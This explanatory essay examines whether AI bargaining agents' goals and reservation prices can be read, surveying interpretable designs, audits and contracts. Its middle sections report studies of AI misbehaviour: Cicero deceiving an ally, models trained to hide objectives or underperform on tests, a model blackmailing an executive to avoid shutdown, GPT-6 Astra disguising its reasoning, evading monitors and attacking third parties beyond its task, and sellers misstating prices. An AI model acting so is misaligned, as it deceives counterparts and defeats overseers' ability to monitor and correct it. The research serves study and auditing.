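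Florijn and colleagues extend this to a series of proposals before a deadline. Their algorithm builds the series by repeatedly adding whichever proposal raises expected utility most, and they prove that this series is optimal as long as the estimated chances of acceptance stay fixed.

A counterpart that reads an agent's utility function and reservation value knows which deals the agent should accept, but to predict what the agent will propose, it also needs to know what the agent believes the counterpart will accept. For example, if Bo thought Ace would accept sushi with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the expected utility of proposing sushi would fall to 0.27, and Bo would propose Italian even though its tastes and fallback had not changed.

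### One formula, used in two ways

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran a tournament that lets us compare agents that consult an objective when they act with agents that only trained on it. They simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggle over prices, and a matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. Eight of the nine kinds of agent scored prices the same way, by where they fall between the worst price the agent may accept (0) and its target (1). On a route with a reference price of $2,000, for example, the lowest price a carrier may accept is $1,850 and its target is $2,150, so $2,000 scores 0.5.

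The optimising agents estimate the expected score of many candidate prices at every turn and offer the one with the highest estimate. The reinforcement-learning agents received the score as a reward in training, and their networks then chose prices without calculating the score. A counterpart that asked either kind of agent for its objective would get much the same formula.

No kind of agent won in every market condition. When the numbers of shippers and carriers were equal, an optimising carrier tied for the lead with a reinforcement-learning carrier and one that had learned by imitation. When shippers were scarce, the match rate of the reinforcement-learning carrier, which had trained only in isolated negotiations, fell from 62% to 16%. A second reinforcement-learning agent, which had trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91%. As a shipper, however, it earned less than all eight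 rivals in two of the three market conditions. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between the agent's numerical inputs in training and those in the tournament, a fault that nobody could have found by reading the reward.

The rules of the market also forced all nine kinds of agent to respect their floors, since an offer beyond the floor forfeited the negotiation. But the formula determined how far above the floor an agent would hold out only for agents that optimised the formula at each turn.

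### Reward machines

A reward machine is a way to write a training reward so that its structure is visible. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small set of states, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur and a reward attached to each state. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward. Collecting the coffee moves it to a second state, and reaching the office from there gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Breaking a decoration ends the task with no reward.

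This is a clear account of what the designer wanted. After training, the robot's network still takes the machine's current state as an input, so an observer can tell whether the robot is fetching the coffee or delivering it. The machine depends on a separate function that reports events such as "coffee collected", which in a real office would need a vision system. It also has a fixed number of states, so it can't count events without limit.

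A reward machine for bargaining might give the agent a reward equal to its share of the prize if the parties sign a deal, and 0.4 if the talks fail. The agent's reservation value can be lower than 0.4, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the talks would take three more steps to fail, failure is worth 0.4 × 0.9³ now, or about 0.29, so a perfectly trained agent would accept a share of 0.3. A less well-trained agent could have almost any threshold in situations it seldom met in training, and its reward machine would look the same.

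Designers also use written rules to guide training directly. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rules such as "pick up a key of the same colour as the door" influence a network's choices while it learns. Because the rules may be wrong, the designers assign them a confidence level. A counterpart that read these rules would know how the network had been guided, but would have to test the network to find out whether its behaviour follows them.

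### Game players that follow logical rules

Some agents keep their rules after training and use them to choose actions. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced one called NUDGE in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. NUDGE starts with a trained neural network and a bare rule for each action. It adds conditions to the rules one at a time and keeps the rules that best match the network's choices. It then gives each remaining rule a weight, which it adjusts by trial and error to score more points. One of the finished rules makes the agent go right if it has no key and the key is to its right.

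People can edit such rules. In one game, a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. For a version in which colour mattered instead of size, Delfosse and colleagues replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" without retraining. NUDGE scored 3.26, while a neural agent trained on the original game scored −0.37. However, the designers have to supply every condition NUDGE can use in its rules.

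Rules also cope badly with fast reactions. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore ran a neural network alongside the rules, which they had a language model write:

chance of an action = β × network's choice + (1 − β) × rules' choice

Another set of readable rules determines β. In Kangaroo, these rules switch control to the network when a monkey or a coconut is near and to the logical rules when nothing is around. The table compares the scores with those of two standard neural agents, DQN and PPO.

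| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

BlendRL did far better than rules alone and better than two neural agents, DQN and PPO, although both are well below the best neural Atari players. The improvement depends on an opaque network that takes over when the agent is in danger. A bargaining agent built this way might follow legible rules during routine bargaining but switch to the network as soon as the other side made a threat, which is when that side would most want to understand the agent's decisions.

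Neither NUDGE nor BlendRL contains a written objective that it uses during play. Both were trained on the score, and Shindo and colleagues point out that BlendRL does no planning. A later test showed that inferring an agent's goal from its rules can be misleading. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers. BlendRL's rules send the submarine towards divers and then to the surface once it has collected all six, so a reader would expect the agent to rescue them. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) tested BlendRL in the full game. It had the highest score of all the agents they compared but never completed a rescue.

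GRAIL is a successor to BlendRL in which the agent learns what conditions such as "left of the ladder" mean, starting from a language model's rough definitions. In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, it scored 3,625, about the same as with definitions written by experts (3,683), whereas the language model's definitions alone gave at most 1,112. Some of the learned meanings were wrong. In some runs, "on the ladder" was biased towards the top floor even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned the largest reward. This is a case of leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes, and here the extra information came from the goal.

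### Cicero

The best-known neurosymbolic negotiator is Cicero, which researchers at Meta described in the journal *Science* in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once. Promises aren't binding, so a player has to persuade others to cooperate and judge who will keep their word.

Cicero's planner predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and looked for moves with a good expected result. It also penalised moves that human players would be unlikely to make, because an agent that plays strangely is hard to cooperate with. The planner then passed an intent to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The intent listed the moves Cicero planned to make and those it sought from the recipient, and the language model wrote a message consistent with them. Filters removed messages that made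 no sense or revealed too much.

In 40 games in an online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Before every message, Cicero recorded its intent, a short list of moves. A counterpart who could read that list could check whether Cicero planned to do what it was promising.

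Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because its messages followed from the moves it planned at the time. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the same waters. Meta's description is compatible with many broken promises, because Cicero replanned as the game went on and could drop a move it had sincerely announced. Replanning is a less natural explanation for the England case, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it promised to help England. Whether or not Cicero was honest, the intent behind its messages covered only moves. It didn't specify how much better an offer had to be for Cicero to abandon an ally, which depended on the planner's estimates of how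 the game would turn out.

### Language models joined to planners

Recent systems instead use a language model to write the symbolic part, such as the rules in BlendRL and GRAIL. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe another system, by Lehrach and colleagues, in which a language model writes an explicit model of a game and a search procedure uses it to choose moves. In the large majority of the games tested, this agent beat a language model that chose its moves directly. These were classic games with fixed rules, where the model of the game can also contain the condition for winning. When it does, the objective is written down and the agent uses it at every move.

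Language models also did poorly on their own in the freight market. Nine of them lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised agents, one an optimiser and the other trained by imitation, and won none. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and one of the nine timed out on most of its turns, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. But it does show that an explicit optimiser can compete successfully in a narrow market.

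These combinations have worked on Atari games, classic games with known rules, and bargaining over a single price. None of these tasks tests negotiation in ordinary language nearly as well as Diplomacy does. A planner for open-ended bargaining would need a model of what the other party might propose and what would follow from each agreement, and nobody can write down such a model as completely as the rules of a board game.

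### A reservation price in the instructions

Owners can give a language model an explicit objective by telling it what to accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), the instructions for each buyer and seller agent state its role, the item for sale, the rules of the bargaining and its reservation price in plain text. The instructions also describe a character. The buyer of a kilogram of rice, for example, is a shopper on a budget who wants a good deal but will pay a bit more for convenience.

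This form of the design is the easiest to build because it needs no training, planner or utility function. The owner can change the price by editing one line, and a counterpart with access to the instructions could read the price in seconds.

It is also the easiest form to contradict. The supplier's program has a line of code that compares each offer with the reservation value, but a language model has none, so the price is one of many influences on its decisions. The buyer's preference for convenience may conflict with it, and the owner could add an instruction that the counterpart never sees or fine-tune the model to drive a harder bargain. The models also readily write one thing when their instructions contain another. A judge that knew the true prices rated the informed agents at about 1 out of 4 for honesty, and one seller with a reservation price of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

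An owner could make the price binding by adding a program that blocks any deal below it. This protects the owner but gives the counterpart only a lower bound on the seller's reservation price. If the program blocks sales below $1.29, the counterpart knows that the seller will never take $1.20, but not whether it would take $1.30, because the language model might refuse everything under $1.60. To reveal the reservation price, the program would also have to accept every offer above it, and few owners would want that.

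### The parts that remain learned

Even when a planning agent has a written utility function, neural networks compute most of its inputs. As with a concept bottleneck, the counterpart can see exactly how heavily the supplier's utility function penalizes late payment, but not what the supplier's network will classify as late.

The reservation value may also be a prediction. In GENIUS it is a constant, but for a real agent it depends on what will happen without a deal. Florijn and colleagues name uncertain fallbacks, such as other negotiations still in progress, as the next step for their method. Suppose an agent is also talking to another buyer, and a network estimates a one-half chance of a deal worth 0.6. Otherwise the agent gets 0.2, so the fallback is worth 0.4. If the network raises its estimate to three quarters, the fallback rises to 0.5 with no change to the utility function. The counterpart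 can read the new number but can't check whether the change was justified. An owner that wanted a better offer could train the network to overestimate the chance of the other deal.

Learned value estimates make the objective harder to read. A planner can rarely follow every line of play to the end, so it stops after a few steps and uses a network to estimate the value of the position. BlendRL also leaves this kind of estimate to networks and writes none of it as logic. If a negotiation usually takes ten rounds and the planner looks two rounds ahead, the written formula scores only the deals that could close within those two rounds. The agent relies on the network's estimate for everything else, including whether to hold out. The formula shaped that estimate during training, so for most of the negotiation the agent is like one with a written reward and no planner.

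## The case for leaving agents opaque and checking them by other means

Every readable design described so far either contains a learned part that nobody can read or has worked only on small tasks. An owner could reasonably use the best opaque agent available instead and let the counterpart check it by auditing the trained network or reading the agent's written reasoning. The parties could also arrange the bargain so that nobody needs to know the agent's goals.

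### What a weaker agent costs its owner

The most capable agents of 2026 are large language models that nobody designed to be interpretable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Interpretable designs are far behind. Weight-sparse networks need far more computation than dense ones, and Steerling-8B's developers compared it only with models of about its own size.

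A small loss of capability is enough to outweigh the benefit of readability to an owner. In the prize example, a proposer that reads the responder's type prevents fights that would destroy 0.1 per encounter on average. Suppose the readable responder is a weaker agent, which would win a fight with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. The reservation values of the resolute and averse types fall to 0.3 and 0, so the proposer offers each 0.1 less. The owner would break even only if it received all of the 0.1 saved by not fighting.

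Some evidence suggests that weaker agents also do worse when everyone can gain from cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play games in which each player is tempted to defect although all would gain from cooperation. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. When players could hand their decision to a neutral mediator, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.87 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". However, capability doesn't explain all the results. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well with its reasoning switched off (0.85), and the small model Qwen3-30B did best when players relied on reputation.

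The main reply to the capability argument is that people often assume the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without demonstrating it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the idea that the two necessarily conflict a myth. She criticises a well-known graph from the US defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions far more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

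Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. She points out that there is no obvious way to profit from selling three rules, so an opaque product may be popular more because of its business model than because of its performance.

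This reply covers only part of a negotiator's job. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and counts of past crimes. The terms of an offer are data of this kind, and a readable rule can weigh them, as the supplier's utility function did in the previous section. But readable models so far are much worse than opaque ones at following an argument in ordinary language. An owner might therefore lose little by using a readable model to decide whether to accept an offer, but would probably lose a lot by requiring one for the agent's use of language.

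### Auditing a network that nobody designed to be read

Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even one that predicts well may rely on different features. For instance, a rule based on race could approximate a model that uses age and criminal history, because the three are correlated, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

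An auditor only needs to discover one hidden goal, which is easier than explaining the whole model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could do this. They taught a language model that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The experiment compared black-box access, which lets auditors see only what a model writes, with white-box access to its internals. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

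A handful of teams auditing one model is too small a sample to show how often audits work, so Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built 56 models to audit. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model's behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and the table shows how it performed with some of the additional tools.

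| Additional tool | What it does | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings of plain text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The audited model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The audited model has to begin its answers with words chosen by a second model | 51.6% |
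| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, so an owner who is bargaining could allow this kind of audit without handing over the weights. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator made a model with this behaviour write as a user, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the favouritism. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

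Supporters of readable designs can reply that the investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had learned to hide. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group. The owner of an averse agent controls its training and would have good reason to choose the method hardest to detect.

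The success rates also overstate how useful the investigator would be to a counterpart, which has to act on one answer instead of ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models with deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to audit than models that acquire them in ordinary training. But the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

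*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduced a white-box method that might improve such audits. The researchers wanted to know which concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They first measured how a small change to the model's internal state at a given layer affects its final state, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages, which gave a matrix J for each layer. With a normalisation step left out, the calculation is:

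word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the internal state the researcher wants to read, and U is the table the model normally uses to turn its final state into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging separates the model's general readiness to mention a concept from what it is writing in one passage.

The team applied this method, the Jacobian lens, to the model Marks and colleagues built. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when a user asked what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. An older method that reads intermediate states without the matrix J found neither word in the model with the objective.

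In another test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When the researchers removed the directions for words that signalled a test, it attempted blackmail in 13. A counterpart that tests an agent with a staged negotiation should therefore worry that the agent will recognise the staging, and can use this method to check whether it has.

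The evidence that the lens can find an unknown goal is weaker. In the test on the hidden-objective model, the researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" because they already knew the objective. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the team doesn't claim that all strategic thinking passes through the states the lens can read. A well-practised behaviour might not use those states. Advocates of readable designs could add that the method requires access to the internals, which an owner may refuse. None of these audits looked for a quantity such as a minimum price, though a number can be a single token.

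### Reasoning in plain text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, can be read without special tools. A bargaining agent's chain of thought might include the lowest offer it intends to accept and why. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the ability to do so might be fragile.

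The usefulness of a model's written reasoning depends on whether it includes what influences the model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to discover biases planted in models. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its reasoning, the better black-box audits worked (a correlation of 0.79). Models often leave such influences out. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The article also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged this measure by showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations it classed as unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures.

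Until recently, there was reason to think that a model couldn't easily disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this inability as a safeguard. Six months later, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed how it reasoned when told to 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%.

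OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes get past its monitors during sabotage tasks. These results came mostly from tests in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so unprompted. That is reassuring for a developer who monitors its own model, but much less so for a counterpart in a negotiation, because the agent's owner writes its instructions and could tell it to leave its true minimum out of its reasoning and give a higher one there instead.

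The trend seems likely to continue. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a similar warning based on the institute's pre-release testing of models.

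Reading more of an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference or published the number of cases, but the monitor may have accepted plausible accounts of bad actions. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors notice problems they would otherwise have missed.

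There is also some evidence that agents could still be monitored if they stopped reasoning in readable text. Some newer models reason in internal states that never become words, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) concludes that such models are not necessarily harder to monitor. In mathematics, monitors trained on translations of the hidden reasoning caught up with monitors that read ordinary text, but in question answering they did not.

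Tests of behaviour can disagree about which of two agents is safer, which weakens the argument that an owner need only check how an agent behaves. OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. When OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard task would go beyond their authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Financial Express reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra completed an attack on third parties outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this much less often when its instructions explicitly said that anything not listed was off limits. The ranking of the two models depended on which situations the testers chose. A counterpart trying to predict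 how an agent will act after talks fail has the same difficulty, because it has to guess which situations would reveal that behaviour.

Supporters of readable designs can reply that chain of thought is legible because of how developers happened to train their models, and that further training can make it illegible. A designer who builds a readable part into the computation has at least some control over whether it stays readable.

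### Contracts and mediators in place of inspection

People make deals with strangers whose minds they can't read, because contracts, courts and reputations make it costly to cheat. The same could work for AI agents. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues used a game of investing in a partner who may keep the returns, one of contributing to a common fund, and one in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. They told every model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. The models played each game without help and under four kinds of mechanism:

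| Mechanism | How it works | Average payoff | After the more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each game is played once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, long history | Partners change, and players see each other's past games and those of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, short history | Partners change, and players see only each other's own past games | 0.32 | Not measured |
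| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract can make cooperation the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version these models played, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A player facing a cooperator now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. A player facing a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does, and neither player has to know anything about the other's character.

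Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the large differences between them were surprising. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the changed incentives explicit, whereas a reputation leaves the agent to interpret a history. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended, far more than under any other mechanism. The models cooperated less when they had the longer history, so more information about other agents doesn't automatically help, though a supporter of readable designs could take the uncertainty as a sign that agents need a better view of each other's intentions.

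The players in these games had no private information about payoffs. Each model's instructions listed every player's payoff for every combination of moves, so all players knew what the others stood to gain or lose without a deal. The results are therefore relevant to Fearon's commitment problem but offer almost no evidence about bargaining when reservation values are unknown.

In the prize example, the proposer could offer a perfectly enforceable contract but would still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.4. It would choose 0.1 for the same reason as before, and a resolute responder would fight rather than sign. A mediator, too, would need to know the responder's type and couldn't learn it just by asking. A fixed share of 0.4 would prevent the fights, but someone would have to know that 0.4 was enough and be able to impose it on a proposer who prefers to gamble on 0.1.

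The mechanisms also need someone to enforce them. In the experiment, the software applied each contract's payments automatically and carried out the mediator's published plan. A commercial platform might do something similar for its agents, but parties that can resort to force may have no higher authority to collect a payment. Tewolde wants to test the mechanisms next against deceptive opponents and in settings where agents see only part of the situation, which would bring the experiments closer to a bargain with a hidden reservation value.

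## Can goals and reservation values be read, or only capabilities?

Contracts and mediators don't reveal an agent's hidden reservation value, so a counterpart that needs to know it has to look for it inside the agent. Researchers disagree about whether the agent contains such a value at all.

The philosopher David Chalmers takes the optimistic side in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be, and would like tools that log the most relevant ones over time. With such a log, the other party in a negotiation could look up what an agent wanted at each point.

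Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger, and the run is consistent with all three. Examining the mouse's internals has a similar problem, because the researcher has to specify the candidate goals beforehand. Inferring goals is even harder when there are two mice. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

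This objection matters less for bargaining than for goals in general. A buyer needs to know which offers the seller would accept and how that would change in other circumstances, not whether the seller ultimately wants money or security. Still, a buyer that meets a refusal is in much the same position as the second mouse.

### How large a goal circuit might be

Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method of Gao and colleagues would scale to goals. Their results don't show this, because they cover only simple behaviours. Nobody has tested whether the 16-fold reduction in circuit size they found also holds for goals. If it did, a goal that took a million edges in a dense network would still take about 62,500 in a sparse one, compared with 9 for closing a string.

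The threshold in a bargaining decision may be harder to read than the step that applies it. A component that compares an offer with a threshold could be small, like the one that chooses between `]` and `]]`. But the threshold itself might depend on the network's estimates of the other side's honesty, the cost of delay and the chance of a better offer, and those estimates could involve most of the network. A reader might then understand the comparison completely and know little about the goal. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so understanding what it does in one decision doesn't show what it does in another.

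### One refusal, many explanations

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent's policy as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner uses those numbers to choose actions. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both.

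Suppose an agent can accept or refuse an offer, and it refuses. Here are three explanations:

| How the agent chooses | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | 0 | −1 | Refuses |
| Refuses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Refuses |

The first agent prefers to refuse, the second would have done better to accept, and the third has no preference. More observations don't help, because the same constructions work for a policy that covers every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof defines a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward.

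The last two explanations look contrived, but an observer can't exclude them by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, contrived explanations are very simple because they require little more than a description of the policy. A sensible explanation must also describe where and how badly the agent errs. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of preferences from its opposite.

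People still infer one another's preferences all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

Their subject was human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy. A counterpart may be able to inspect how an AI agent chooses, as it could not with a person. Inspection would quickly expose a planner that ignored its rewards. But a counterpart that found one component that outputs 40 and another that adds 30 would still have to decide what the two numbers stood for. An agent with an explicit objective comes closest to avoiding this problem, because its designer builds the planner and the reward as separate parts and can say which is which.

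### Differences in reward that never show

Even if the counterpart knows that the agent chooses optimally, several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which ones. Some of the differences between these functions don't affect a bargain. If a designer doubles every reward, for example, the agent accepts the same offers as before.

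Another harmless change is potential shaping, which gives each stage of a task a number Φ and adjusts the reward for moving between stages:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next stage) − Φ(current stage)

Suppose γ, the factor by which the agent discounts each step of delay, is 0.9, and Φ is 1 for the final round of talks and 0 everywhere else. Entering the final round adds 0.9 to the agent's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted to the time of entry, so the two cancel. The agent's choices stay the same, but a reader who found the bonus might wrongly conclude that the agent valued final rounds.

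A third difference can mislead a counterpart badly. When an action has several possible outcomes, the agent's choice depends only on the average reward. In the prize example, two responders might each have even odds of winning a fight and a fighting cost of 0.1. One values winning at 1 and losing at 0, while the other values either result at 0.5. Both expect 0.4 from a fight, so they behave identically. If the chance of winning rises to 0.8, the first expects 0.7 and the second still expects 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of the outcomes change, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can imply any average reward.

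Behaviour also reveals little about outcomes that the agent avoids. If a rational responder has always accepted 0.4, a fight is worth at most 0.4 to it, but could be worth 0.1 or far less. The resolute and averse types differ in this value, so a record of peaceful deals can't show which type the responder is.

A counterpart with a copy of the agent could try to infer its goal by testing it in many environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that only the optimal policies for several environments can fully determine a reward function. Arghal, Chen and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet the conditions for identifying a goal this way, which are that the agent observes its situation fully, chooses optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness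 in Language Model Agents*, 2026). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, if the agent's rationality is unknown, the goal may remain ambiguous even after tests in more environments.

### A seller that refuses anything under 70

An owner values an item at 40, so selling it for any price above 40 is better than no deal, but the owner's agent refuses every price under 70. A buyer has a copy of the agent, which it can reset after each question, and knows that the agent's lowest acceptable price is a whole number from 1 to 100.

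The buyer can find the threshold by halving the range with each offer. It offers 50 and the copy refuses, so the threshold is between 51 and 100. The copy then accepts 75, refuses 63 and 69, and accepts 72, 71 and 70, so the threshold is 70. Seven offers are always enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities.

None of the seller's seven answers depends on its cost of 40. A seller with the same strategy and a cost of 10 or 65 would have given the same answers. If the buyer assumes that nobody sells at a loss, it can infer that the cost is at most 70, but this comes from the assumption, not the questions.

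A buyer that knew the agent was perfectly rational would do no better. Suppose the agent has to name one price p and keep to it, and believes that the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Then:

expected profit = (p − 40) × (100 − p) / 100

The agent's expected profit is highest at a price of 70, halfway between its cost of 40 and the 100 it believes is the most a buyer would pay. At that price it makes 30 with probability 0.3, an average of 9. But an agent with a cost of 60 that believed no buyer would pay more than 80 would also choose 70. The buyer therefore can't infer the agent's cost from its threshold without knowing what the agent believes about buyers.

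If the agent's strategy can't change, the buyer needs to know only that the agent won't sell below 70. The seller's reservation value of 40 matters when the strategy might change. A buyer willing to pay 60 would get no deal from this agent, although a price of 50 would leave both sides 10 better off. If the buyer could verify the reservation value, it would know that the talks had failed because of the strategy, and that it might be worth asking the owner for a different one.

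### Where each design would keep the 40

| Design | Where the 40 could be | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse network | In the activity of a channel that the decision depends on | That the circuit is complete and someone has labelled the channel correctly |
| Concept bottleneck | In a concept named "seller's cost" | The labels used in training and the encoder that sets the concept's value |
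| Program | In a line such as `cost = 40` | That this code is running and the owner entered the true cost |
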